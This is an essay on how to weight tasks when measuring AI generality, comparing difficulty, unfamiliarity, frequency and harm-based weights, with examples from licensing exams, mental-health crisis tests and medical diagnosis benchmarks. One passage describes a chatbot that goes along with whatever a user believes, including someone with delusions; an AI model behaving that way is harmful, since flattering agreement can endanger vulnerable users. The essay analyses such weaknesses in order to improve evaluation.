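Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. It predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also cite studies in which human time poorly predicted AI success on video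 tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work. Human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty for software tasks, but a test of generality needs a measure that works across very different fields.

Testers could instead measure difficulty by how often AI systems fail, but then any task that all the systems do badly would count as hard, even if people find it easy. If every current model missed gas leaks, recognising one would count as difficult, and a model that missed them could still score high for generality on Hernández-Orallo's measure. Using human difficulty avoids this problem and suits a definition of AGI that compares AI with people, but it would be harder to justify if intelligence is defined without reference to humans.

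ARC Prize combines the two measures by looking for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". This finds gaps efficiently, but it affects what the scores mean. The designers chose the games partly because AI struggled with similar tasks, so a score below 1% in March showed that a gap existed, not that AI was 1% of the way to being general. Likewise, 100% in December shows that this gap has closed but is little evidence of how many others remain.

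### Hard tasks with little at stake

Weighting by difficulty can still give a dangerous task very little weight. The tester at the clinic could weight each type of case by how long one case takes a doctor, regardless of how often that type comes up. With the times given earlier, including half an hour for an emergency, emergencies carry 29% of the weight, assistant A scores 51% and B scores 86%. But if an emergency only requires the assistant to recognise a heart attack and call an ambulance, which takes two minutes, the weight of emergencies falls to 3%, even though missing a heart attack does as much harm as before.

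Someone who weights tasks by difficulty could reply that they never meant to measure harm. A chess problem can reasonably count for more than an easy emergency in judging how intelligent a system is, but not in judging whether the clinic can rely on it. Hernández-Orallo's approach works better for the clinic, since failing an easy emergency lowers a system's generality more than failing a hard diagnosis does. However, it would penalise failing an equally easy crossword clue just as much.

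### Unfamiliar until someone trains on it

A test of unfamiliar tasks becomes less informative as developers prepare for it. As of December 2025, the highest score ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 37.6%. By then the four main AI companies were reporting their models' ARC-AGI scores, which gave them a reason to improve those scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, concluded that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the subject, and that this had led to "new forms of benchmark contamination". For example, some models used the puzzles' colour code correctly even though no one had explained it to them.

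The 2026 competition shows how much preparation can raise scores. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 36% after its makers trained it from scratch. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, although the two results come from different leaderboards. The commercial model could also write letters and computer programs, which the small one presumably can't. A similar score on the same kind of puzzle was therefore much better evidence of general ability for the commercial model than for the small one.

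A task can be new to one system and routine for another, which is a serious problem for weighting tasks by unfamiliarity. Giving the task the same weight for both systems would reward the developer who had prepared for it. Setting a separate weight for each system would require knowing what was in its training data, which developers rarely publish, and the systems' total scores would no longer be comparable.

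The alternative is to keep writing new tasks and hide them until the test. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas. But hiding the tasks doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 81% in nine months, even in the standard set-up. The rise could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games or both, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

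## Weighting tasks by the cost of failure

A missed heart attack does the same damage whether spotting one takes a doctor two minutes or thirty. Anyone who wants a score to reflect that damage can derive the weights in a few lines. Write f for a task type's share of all cases, p for the system's success rate on it, and h for the harm that one failure does. The harm to expect from an average case is

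H = f₁(1 − p₁)h₁ + f₂(1 − p₂)h₂ + … + fₙ(1 − pₙ)hₙ

A system that failed every case would do harm T, the sum of f × h over all the types. If each type's weight is its own f × h divided by T, the weighted score becomes

S = 1 − H ÷ T

The gap between a system's score and 100% is then proportional to the harm it does. If one unit is the harm of one bad routine note, assistant A at the clinic does 7.5 units of harm per case and B does 1.5. A is about five times as harmful as B, although it scored higher when cases counted equally.

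Frequency stays in the formula because a failure that never happens harms nobody, so a task doesn't gain weight just by being rare. Emergencies go from 1% of the weight to 63% because missing one does a thousand times the harm of a bad note. If errors on an equally rare form did no more harm than a bad note, the form would carry less than 0.1%. Like frequency weights, these weights don't change when a tester splits one task type into ten.

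### What licensing exams do

Licensed professions faced this problem long before AI researchers did. An exam for doctors or nurses has room for a few hundred questions at most, so its designers must decide how many to devote to situations that candidates will rarely see. They usually start with a practice analysis, which *Practice Analysis* (Knapp and Knapp, 1995) describes as the systematic collection of data on what a profession's members do and what they need to know to do it. This is most often a survey in which practitioners rate a long list of tasks for frequency and for importance or "criticality".

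The designers then have to combine the two ratings. A common method, associated with the testing specialist Michael Kane, is to multiply them. *Determining the weighting and relative importance of CanMEDS roles and competencies* (Stutsky, Singer and Renaud, 2012) applied this method to ratings by Canadian doctors, who scored from 1 to 5 how often they used each competency and how serious the consequences would be if they performed it badly or not at all. Medical expertise had the highest average product, 17.7 out of 25, and health advocacy had the lowest, 11.9. Only 88 of nearly 3,300 doctors answered, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than for its results.

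*The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* recommends that medical teachers multiply how often a condition occurs by its effect on the patient's health, then allot exam questions in proportion to the result. This is equivalent to weighting by expected harm. A 20-question exam built this way for the clinic would have 12 or 13 questions on emergencies and about one on routine notes.

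Other ways of combining the ratings can give rare tasks much less weight. *Practice analysis of junior doctors in Ethiopia* adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. It rates frequency from 1 to 5 but importance only from 1 to 3, so frequency can change the total by twice as much. Bergstrom and Stahl (1999), in *Rasch At Work*, describe a nursing speciality that surveyed 427 people and considered dropping any task that scored low on either scale. That rule could remove one of the profession's most critical tasks from the exam because it was rare.

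Knapp and Knapp advise designers not to base weights on the survey alone. Citing a 1983 chapter by Rakel, they write that some problems are "uncommon, but harmful if missed" and may need more emphasis than the survey data would give them. They also report Kane's advice that frequency should not count heavily, because a licence exists to protect the public. In their account, a committee of experts makes the final decision.

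A rare danger may deserve more weight than its frequency times its harm, which is what the expected-harm formula gives it. Ratings may understate the harm, and people find common failures sooner than rare ones. A clinic will notice within days that an AI assistant writes bad notes, and can then correct it or stop using it, but the clinic may rely on the same assistant for much longer before anyone discovers that it misses a rare disease.

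### Unsafe colleagues and approved terminology

NCSBN, the organisation behind the US nursing exam, publishes its frequency and importance ratings, so we can see what multiplying them would do. Its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) analysed answers from 3,897 newly licensed nurses about 149 activities. Each nurse rated 24 or 25 activities, so every activity has roughly 600 to 700 ratings. The nurses reported how many times they had done each activity on their last working day, up to "5 times or more". They rated importance from 1 to 5, on a scale that referred to patients' safety and the threat of complications or distress. A panel of ten nurses, who worked with, taught or supervised new nurses or were newly licensed themselves, rated the same activities separately.

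| Activity | Frequency | Importance | Frequency × importance | Importance according to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or escalating a colleague's unsafe practice | 1.98 | 4.59 | 9.1 | 4.20 |
| Using approved terminology in records | 4.67 | 4.35 | 20.3 | 4.20 |

Multiplying the ratings gives terminology more than twice the weight of unsafe practice, although the nurses considered terminology less important. The fourth column is only an illustration, because NCSBN's report lists the ratings separately without multiplying them. NCSBN uses the ratings as evidence when it reviews the exam's plan, which divides the content among broad categories of nursing, such as management of care, rather than single activities.

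The product favours terminology because the importance ratings hardly vary. Across all 149 activities, average importance runs from 3.35 to 4.91, so the highest is about 1.5 times the lowest. Average frequency runs from 0.59 to 4.88, a ratio of more than eight. Multiplying the two therefore ranks the activities mostly by frequency. Stutsky and colleagues describe this as a common limitation of the method, and recommend stretching the criticality ratings when they vary much less than the frequency ratings.

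### A thousandfold difference on a five-point scale

Even if raters used the whole scale, a 5 would count only five times as much as a 1, while the clinic's harms range from 1 to 1,000. Suppose its doctors rate the harm of a failure as 1 for routine notes, 2 for common complaints, 4 for unusual diagnoses and 5 for emergencies. These ratings rank the harms correctly, but multiplying them by frequency gives emergencies less than 4% of the weight instead of 63%. Assistant A then scores 88.7% and B 88.3%, whereas with the actual harms A scored 53% and B 90%.

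A tester could instead let each point stand for a tenfold increase in harm, so that a five-point scale runs from 1 to 10,000. (Microsoft's study of Copilot used the same idea with doublings.) This would work for the clinic, but not for the nurses' ratings. The nurses' average ratings for the two activities differ by only 0.24 points, so failing to escalate would count as about 1.7 times as harmful as a lapse in terminology. Terminology is 2.4 times as frequent, so it would still get more weight. Escalation would get more weight only if each point stood for more than about 36 times the harm. No such conversion would help with the panel's ratings, because the panel rated both activities equally important.

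The survey asks how important an activity is, but almost everything a nurse does for a patient is important. A better question for this purpose would be how much harm typically follows when a nurse fails at the activity once, with answers such as "brief discomfort", "a longer stay in hospital" and "death". The frequency scale also loses information, because a nurse who uses approved terminology five times a day gives the same answer as one who uses it fifty times.

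### Testing pilots on emergencies they may never meet

Aviation largely ignores how rare the most dangerous events are when it tests pilots. Airline pilots return regularly to a simulator, where an examiner gives them situations such as an engine failure during take-off, which many pilots never experience in a real flight. If tasks were weighted by hours or wages, handling an engine failure would count for almost nothing in a pilot's job, but a pilot who can't handle one in the simulator doesn't pass, even if their landings are smooth. Simulators make this testing practical, because an examiner can produce more emergencies in an afternoon than most pilots meet in a career.

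Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, mention exams for pilots and air traffic controllers among those that single out critical items, which other researchers have called "killer" items because one wrong answer can fail the candidate.

### Unsafe or narrow?

The case for weighing the harm of failures when testing AI starts from how we judge people. A hospital would not call a doctor competent who wrote perfect letters but missed every emergency, even if the doctor succeeded at 99% of tasks overall. It is hard to see why an AI system should be judged differently. People who hear that a system is general are also likely to trust it with whatever comes up, including the tasks where a mistake does the most harm.

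The reply is that a doctor who freezes in emergencies is unsafe, not narrow. If the same doctor can write software, run a restaurant and speak four languages, they have an unusually wide range of abilities but still shouldn't have a medical licence. On this view, weighting tasks by harm measures a system's fitness for a particular use rather than its generality.

The literature on licensing supports this reply. Knapp and Knapp say that a licensing exam covers the minimum candidates need to avoid endangering the public, and that this may have little to do with success in the profession. In a handbook on such exams, Kane and Clauser write that low scores should indicate that a candidate is likely to be ineffective in practice, but high scores need not indicate superior performance. Such an exam is enough for deciding whom to keep out, but a measure of generality also has to distinguish a broad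 system from a very broad one.

Harm also depends on where someone uses the system. Suppose the clinic hires a nurse who catches nine in ten of the emergencies an assistant misses. The average harm of a miss falls from 1,000 to 100, and the weight of emergencies falls from 63% to 14%. A's score rises from 53% to 57% and B's drops from 90% to 85%, though neither assistant has changed. It would be strange to conclude that hiring a nurse made A more general and B less so.

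A defender of harm weights can answer that task frequencies also depend on the setting. Majumdar's framework defines generality as expected performance over some distribution of tasks, and multiplying each task's frequency by the harm from failing at it, then dividing by the total, gives a valid distribution. The framework therefore allows harm weights, but this gives no reason to prefer them to any others.

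The objection holds against using harm to measure breadth in general. It is much weaker when "general" means able to take over people's work, because an airline can't give a pilot's job to a system that can't handle an engine failure. High stakes are also a good reason to include a task in the test battery. A tester who leaves out emergencies can't claim to have tested the work of a clinic. After including them, the tester can report breadth and expected harm as separate figures.

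### Whose estimate of harm?

Multiplying by harm requires numerical ratings of harm, and people disagree about them. NCSBN's nurses and its panel differed by up to 1.14 points on a five-point scale, and the nurses tended to give higher ratings. Measurement Research Associates' *Practice Analysis Issues and Methods* (2009) suggests that practitioners may be the best judges of frequency, while some research favours leaving criticality to experts. It isn't clear who the experts are for an AI system used by millions of people. The harms also differ in kind, and can include a death, a lost house or a humiliating letter. A developer also has an interest in rating its own system's failures as harmless.

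Rough numbers can still be enough to compare two systems. At the clinic, A would do less harm than B only if the harm figures for unusual diagnoses and emergencies were both more than 40 times too high. Doctors rarely disagree by that much. Absolute scores depend more on the exact figures, as the example of the nurse showed, so a clinic can be much more confident that B is safer than A than that B deserves a score of 90%.

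Testers can also avoid part of the problem by rating failures after they happen instead of rating task types in advance. With a single harm figure for "routine notes", a clumsy sentence counts as much as a missing penicillin allergy. If experts rate the harm of each mistake a system makes in a test, the tester can divide the total by the number of cases to get H without any weights. Some exams do something similar. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl describe a US medical licensing test that gave negative points for critical errors. Rating each mistake takes a lot of expert time, and it can only count mistakes that occur during the test.

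### When one task swamps the score

Expected-harm weights can also let a single task dominate the score. Suppose that once in 100,000 cases the clinic sees the first patient of a new epidemic, and that missing this patient does 10,000 times the harm of missing an ordinary emergency. This task then carries 86% of the weight. An assistant that recognises the patient but fails at everything else would score 86%, far above the 14% for an assistant that fails only at this task.

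This result may be correct as a measure of expected harm, and a health ministry might well prefer the first assistant if someone else wrote the notes. But it is an absurd measure of how much the two assistants can do. It also depends on the chance of an epidemic and the damage it would do, the two numbers the tester knows least about. If the damage were ten times smaller, the weight would fall from 86% to 39%.

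One way to keep a single type of task from dominating the score is to cap the weight of each type, at 20% for example. Another is to weight by the logarithm of harm, so that a tenfold increase in harm adds a fixed amount to the weight. But with either method the score no longer tracks expected harm, which was the reason for using these weights, and the cap is arbitrary.

### A minimum instead of a weight

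Many licensing exams use a simpler solution. Examiners score most of the exam in the ordinary way, but a candidate who makes any error on a short list fails whatever the total. Candidates therefore have to pass only the dangerous types of task rather than every type.

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl studied a year of results from an American dental exam of this kind, in which 284 candidates carried out 882 procedures on real or simulated patients. Most errors were minor, such as leaving a cavity not quite ready for its filling, and lost the candidate some points. Others were critical, such as drilling so deep that the tooth needed a crown, and a single critical error meant failing the exam. Three examiners worked independently, and an error counted only if at least two of them recorded it.

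For dentists, at least, a good average was weak evidence that someone would avoid the worst mistakes. Leaving aside root canals, where every error was critical, candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures. In 22 of these, critical errors were the only reason, and in another 5 the candidate would also have failed on points. Only 9 of the 31 would have failed on an ordinary points total. Minor and critical errors were correlated overall (0.38), but for one type of filling the correlation was just 0.06. All 11 candidates who failed that procedure did so because of a critical error, and none of them had made too many minor ones.

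The same data show the main weakness of the method. Of 280 critical errors that an examiner recorded, a second examiner confirmed only 40%. The rate for minor errors was even lower, at 23%, but disputes over critical errors matter more because one can lose a candidate the licence rather than just a point. A test of an AI system would need critical errors that graders can recognise reliably. "Did not tell a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance" would probably qualify, while "showed poor judgement" would not.

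The list must also stay short. In another chapter of the same handbook, Amanda Clauser and Mark Raymond warn that many errors may look critical in a profession heavily responsible for public safety, and that a list of disasters doesn't cover the skills used on an ordinary day. Those skills still need a normal score.

If an AI system has to meet a minimum, nobody has to decide whether a missed emergency is 500 or 5,000 times worse than a bad note. People only have to agree that emergencies belong on the list and how many misses they would accept. If the clinic accepts at most two misses in its 100 emergencies, the minimum is 98%. Assistant A fails by a wide margin. B also fails, with 95%, although its harm-weighted score of 90% looked respectable. The clinic can decide not to leave B alone with emergencies and still describe it as the broader of the two assistants. The clinic still uses estimates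 of harm to set the minimum, but they no longer distort the measure of breadth.

### Handing the case to a specialist

Human professionals don't deal with every rare case themselves. We expect a family doctor to suspect a blocked artery and send the patient to hospital, not to operate. Nursing treats this as a skill in its own right. Every nurse who answered NCSBN's question about recognising their own and others' limits, and using the available resources, said it applied to their work. They rated its importance at 4.68, slightly above escalating unsafe practice. Assessing whether a patient needs a referral, a separate item, scored 4.20.

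Whether an AI system should get credit for a referral depends on how the tester defines the task. A system that notices the signs of a heart attack and calls an ambulance has completed the task "recognise a medical emergency" but not "treat a heart attack". A tester can treat these as two task types and credit the system only with the first. This matches how people talk about doctors, since they see referring patients as part of being a good family doctor but don't call a family doctor a heart surgeon for doing it.

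A score based on expected harm must also count the harm from unnecessary referrals, or a system could score perfectly by referring every case. An assistant might flag 95 of the clinic's 100 emergencies and wrongly flag 5% of its other 9,900 cases. It would raise 495 false alarms, so about five in six of its referrals would be unnecessary. If each false alarm does two units of harm in worry and delay, together they add 990 units to the 5,000 from the five missed emergencies, for a total of 5,990. Referring everybody would miss no emergencies but do 19,800 units of harm, more than three times as much.

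A tester should therefore count a failure differently when the assistant admits it is unsure and refers the patient. Assistant A fails to diagnose 50 of its 100 emergencies correctly. If it told those 50 patients that nothing was wrong, each mistake carries the full harm. If it told 40 of them that it wasn't sure and they should go to hospital at once, it did nearly everything the clinic needed for those 40. A test that records only whether the diagnosis was right would rate both versions of A as equally dangerous.

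Referral works only if someone can take the case. A clinic's assistant can refer difficult cases to a hospital, but a system meant to do most of the work people now do can't keep sending such cases back to people, because treating those patients is part of that work. If it passes a case to another AI system or a specialised program, the tester should judge the combination, in line with Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system, tools included. Referral then counts as full success if the specialist program can treat the patient.

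## Whether systems that do common tasks well also do rare, critical ones

The weight of rare tasks matters only if a system's success on them differs from its success on common tasks. Write c for its success rate on common tasks, r for its rate on rare ones and w for the weight of the rare ones. The score is then

S = (1 − w)c + wr = c − w(c − r)

so the weight multiplies the gap between the two rates. This is why switching from frequency weights to harm weights cut assistant A's score from 94% to 53% but barely changed B's. When skill carries over from common tasks to rare ones, people who weight by frequency and people who weight by harm will therefore give a system nearly the same score.

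There are two reasons to expect skill at common tasks to carry over to rare ones. The tasks often draw on the same knowledge and reasoning, and a language model's training text covers far more diseases than any doctor has read about. But a habit that helps in ordinary conversation can do harm in an emergency. For example, a chatbot that goes along with whatever the user believes is pleasant to use when planning a birthday party, but it is dangerous for someone who thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

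Skill could also carry over in a weaker sense, in which the systems that are best at common tasks are also best at rare ones. If every model scored 40 points lower on emergencies than on routine work, a test of routine work would still show which model was best with emergencies, but the clinic would be wrong to trust even that model with them.

### People in crisis

Few of a chatbot's users are in a mental health crisis in any given week, but if the chatbot is widely used, that can still be many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares for ChatGPT, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied two of them to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The last two columns show how often GPT-5 responded as OpenAI intended in difficult test conversations, before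 and after an update in October 2025.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | People per week | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

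Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users as suicidal, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes.

The earlier GPT-5's skill at common tasks didn't carry over to a rare, critical one. *A Definition of AGI* gave it full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but it responded as intended in only 27% of the test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. OpenAI then trained it on such conversations, with help from more than 170 clinicians, and its score rose to 92%. Its general ability can hardly have changed much in the couple of months between the two versions, so a test of common tasks would have missed most of the improvement. Weighting tasks by frequency would also have hidden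 it, since only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The 27% may make the older model look weaker than it is. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and if it chose them partly because the older model had failed at them, that model was bound to do badly. Responses also had to follow OpenAI's written guides, which it was refining as part of the same project, so the older model had not been trained to quite the same standard.

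For the same reason, multiplying the updated model's 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would not give the number of people ChatGPT failed. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, it gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in responses that broke its guides. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, 42,000 of them would still get a response that broke the guides if the earlier rate was 10%, and 4,200 would if it was 1%.

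An automated grader produced the percentages in the table, using more than 1,000 conversations of each kind. Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o, and found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer about severe mental health symptoms. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so a score of 91% depends partly on whose judgement the grader follows.

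OpenAI both set the standard for these tests and ran them. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* mentions an outside study from a few months earlier, which concluded that chatbots needed to fix how they respond to suicidal users. OpenAI's results describe a model from 2025, and the company has released several generations since. The results are still useful because they show that a strong general model can have a serious weakness in a rare task, and that a developer can fix it quickly once it looks for it.

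### Emergencies among ordinary health questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes both ordinary and dangerous conversations, whereas OpenAI's crisis tests contain no ordinary ones for comparison. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, describes 5,000 realistic health conversations on subjects including emergency referrals and global health, with grading criteria written by medical experts.

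In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 out of 1 on a medical benchmark, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. Scores varied by subject, so the overall score is a poor guide to how a model handles emergencies. The comparison with doctors is even weaker, because doctors don't usually answer medical questions in chat messages, and The Decoder suspects that this format suits AI better.

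HealthBench also measures how bad a model's worst answers are. The tester collects several answers to each question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these scores over all the questions. With 16 answers to each question, o3's score was about a third below its ordinary average. This shows that a model that can produce the right answer doesn't always do so. Most answers earn partial credit, so the drop doesn't mean that a third of the answers were dangerous. If a chatbot mishandles a particular emergency 2% of the time, and 16 people describe that emergency to it, there is a 28% chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer.

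Real emergency patients are a harder test than written conversations. Researchers at Harvard gave OpenAI's o1-preview classic training cases and the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Across the reasoning tasks, its answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, according to M3 Global Research. In *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported that the figure was 67% for early emergency cases. Some of that drop may reflect how little anyone knows about a patient who has just arrived, and with 76 patients the 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

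The model was also giving second opinions, not making real-time decisions in an emergency department, as Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. A model that can identify a heart attack from a chart may still miss one in a conversation that began with a question about indigestion.

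A high rate of correct diagnoses can also hide weakness in the skill that catches rare dangers. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. This means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which doctors do to rule out the dangerous ones, however unlikely. A model that names only the most likely condition will be right about most patients but may never mention a condition that kills one in a thousand.

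### A bigger lead on harder cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best evidence in the other direction. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth questions expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

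The test turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated patients. The AI or human doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. Another language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for tests the original article doesn't mention. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

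*Science* published a larger version of the study in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it. This version added more typical cases from US emergency departments. The figures below come from a Korean news report by Park (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, and a Ukrainian one by Sizov (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

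| | Very hard published cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| General doctors | 36% | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 79% | About the same as with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt | 72% | About 85% |
| GPT-5.5 in MAI-DxO | Almost 87% | About 85% |

MAI-DxO led the doctors by 47 points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the emergency cases. The lead was larger on the hard cases mostly because the doctors did 11 points worse on them, while the system did 3 points better. With 304 cases, chance alone could move the system's 83% by about 4 points either way, so the two sets may have been equally hard for it. This result is evidence against the assumption that AI does well with ordinary patients but fails with unusual ones.

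With a simple prompt, the newer GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 on the emergency cases but about 7 points worse on the very hard ones, so progress on typical patients didn't carry over to difficult ones. Putting GPT-5.5 into the panel added about 15 points on the hard cases and almost nothing on the emergencies. GPT-5.5 evidently had the knowledge needed for the hard cases, but a simple prompt didn't bring it out.

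Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered an expensive brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. When the same model played the panel, it considered poisons that the patient could have found in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right. Someone who tested o3 only with the simple prompt would have concluded that it couldn't diagnose this case, when a better procedure was enough to fix the failure.

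The lead also looks smaller when the doctors can use reference materials. They solved 22% of the hard cases without them and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. The study included only generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist.

Published puzzles also aren't a sample of patients with rare diseases, because the journal picks cases that are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that lowered a newborn's blood sugar, so a case can be hard because a common disease looked unusual. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test can't measure false alarms, such as suspecting a rare disease in a healthy person.

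Memorising the published answers probably doesn't explain the 2025 results. The researchers kept 56 of the newest cases hidden while they developed the system. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the others. Memorisation is harder to rule out for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and may have been trained on discussions of the same cases.

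### Patients with rare diseases

Rare diseases together affect about one in ten Americans, a figure that Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite in *MIMIC-RD*. They used AI to search for rare diseases in ordinary hospital records rather than in published puzzles, starting with the notes of 1,000 patients from a large hospital database. Four medical students checked what the AI found, and the study kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed.

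The researchers then gave five language models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings, about 128 per patient on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first in about 20% of cases and in its top ten in about 40%. These results are far worse than MAI-DxO's, but the models were also far weaker. All five were open models, which anyone can download, and none was among the strongest of its time.

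The task was also unusually awkward, because a patient in hospital with pneumonia may have a rare disease as well, and then most of the 128 findings are unrelated to the rare disease. The models also couldn't ask questions or order tests, which is how MAI-DxO's panel solved the hand sanitiser case. The low scores are good evidence that a weaker model can't pick a rare disease out of a messy record in one attempt, but they are little evidence of how the best current systems would do with the same patients.

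Other studies give very different numbers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) found that four models named the right disease in 16 to 39% of 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* The newer models did up to 2.3 times as well as the older ones, so skill at rare cases was at least rising as models improved generally. However, television writers choose diseases for drama, and some of the models may have seen the answers because fans have written about the plots online.

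*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes early attempts at using language models for rare diseases as "mixed, often contradictory". To improve on them, the researchers trained an existing general model, DeepSeek-R1, on a large collection of rare-disease records. If skill at common diseases carried over completely, this extra training would add little. But specialised training doesn't always help. In Eiz AlDin and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama 3 trained further on medical text had the right disease in its top ten 26% of the time, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Llama.

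Nearly all of these results come from past cases that already had a diagnosis. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) argues that such cases reveal little about how early a system would have suggested the disease, or whether the doctor would have listened. It therefore includes a randomised trial in which physicians had an AI's help. Timing and the doctor's response matter when judging whether ability carries over to rare cases, because a correct suggestion does the patient little good if it arrives after three years or the doctor ignores it.

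### Rare diseases and new ones

The rare diseases in these studies have all been described before. A language model has probably been trained on those descriptions, so its task is to recognise them. A system could have this skill and still be unable to diagnose a disease that nobody has written about.

The hospital records suggest that models perform worse the less a patient resembles the published descriptions of their disease. Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that patients whose disease a model identified matched those descriptions much more closely than patients whose disease it missed. The models tended to miss people with vague symptoms or with features that seldom accompany the disease. An unusual form of a known disease is therefore already partly unfamiliar to a model, and a new disease is even less familiar.

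Testers can't measure success with new diseases in the usual way, because there is no known diagnosis to check answers against. The closest attempt is *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), which tested an AI called CaBot on 72 cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illness their doctors can't explain. CaBot named the right category of disease in 50 of them, or 69%. For 26 patients the network had reached a diagnosis, and CaBot matched its category 62% of the time. For the other 46 the network had only suggested a diagnosis, and CaBot matched that category 74% of the time. That gap could be due to chance. More importantly, matching a suggested diagnosis shows only that CaBot agrees with the experts, who may be wrong, and this method can't score cases where nobody could suggest a diagnosis.

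When a patient has a disease that nobody has described, a good answer would be something like "this doesn't fit any condition I know, and someone should investigate it today". US doctors responded this way in 1981, when they reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men before anyone had identified AIDS. One such patient might have passed for a medical oddity, but a group of them caused alarm. A chatbot that sees each conversation separately couldn't notice such a group, however well it reasoned about each patient.

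Testers could check whether a system notices when a patient's illness matches no known disease. They could take a model whose training data ended in 2018 and give it the records of early Covid-19 patients, mixed with records of ordinary pneumonia. They could also invent a disease with consistent symptoms and hide a few cases of it among real ones. Either test would have to count false alarms, since most patients who match no description well have an unusual form of a known disease. Doing well with invented diseases would be encouraging, though their inventors will probably borrow from existing ones.

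This gap in testing matters most to people who weight tasks by harm. In the clinic example, the first patient of a new epidemic carried 86% of the total weight. If the disease is also new, most of the score depends on a task that nobody knows how to grade properly, and evidence about documented diseases is only a rough guide to it.

### Comparing like with like

To show that skill on common cases carries over to rare ones, a study needs to test the same system on both, use the same graders for both, and have the same people attempt both for comparison. Suppose an AI gets 95% of common cases right and 80% of rare ones, while doctors who try the same cases fall from 90% to 60%. The doctors' results show that the rare cases were harder and that the AI handled them better than people did. Without those results, the AI's 15-point drop would look like poor carry-over. The drop should still count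 in the AI's overall score, so giving rare cases more weight lowers that score even if the AI outperforms every doctor on them.

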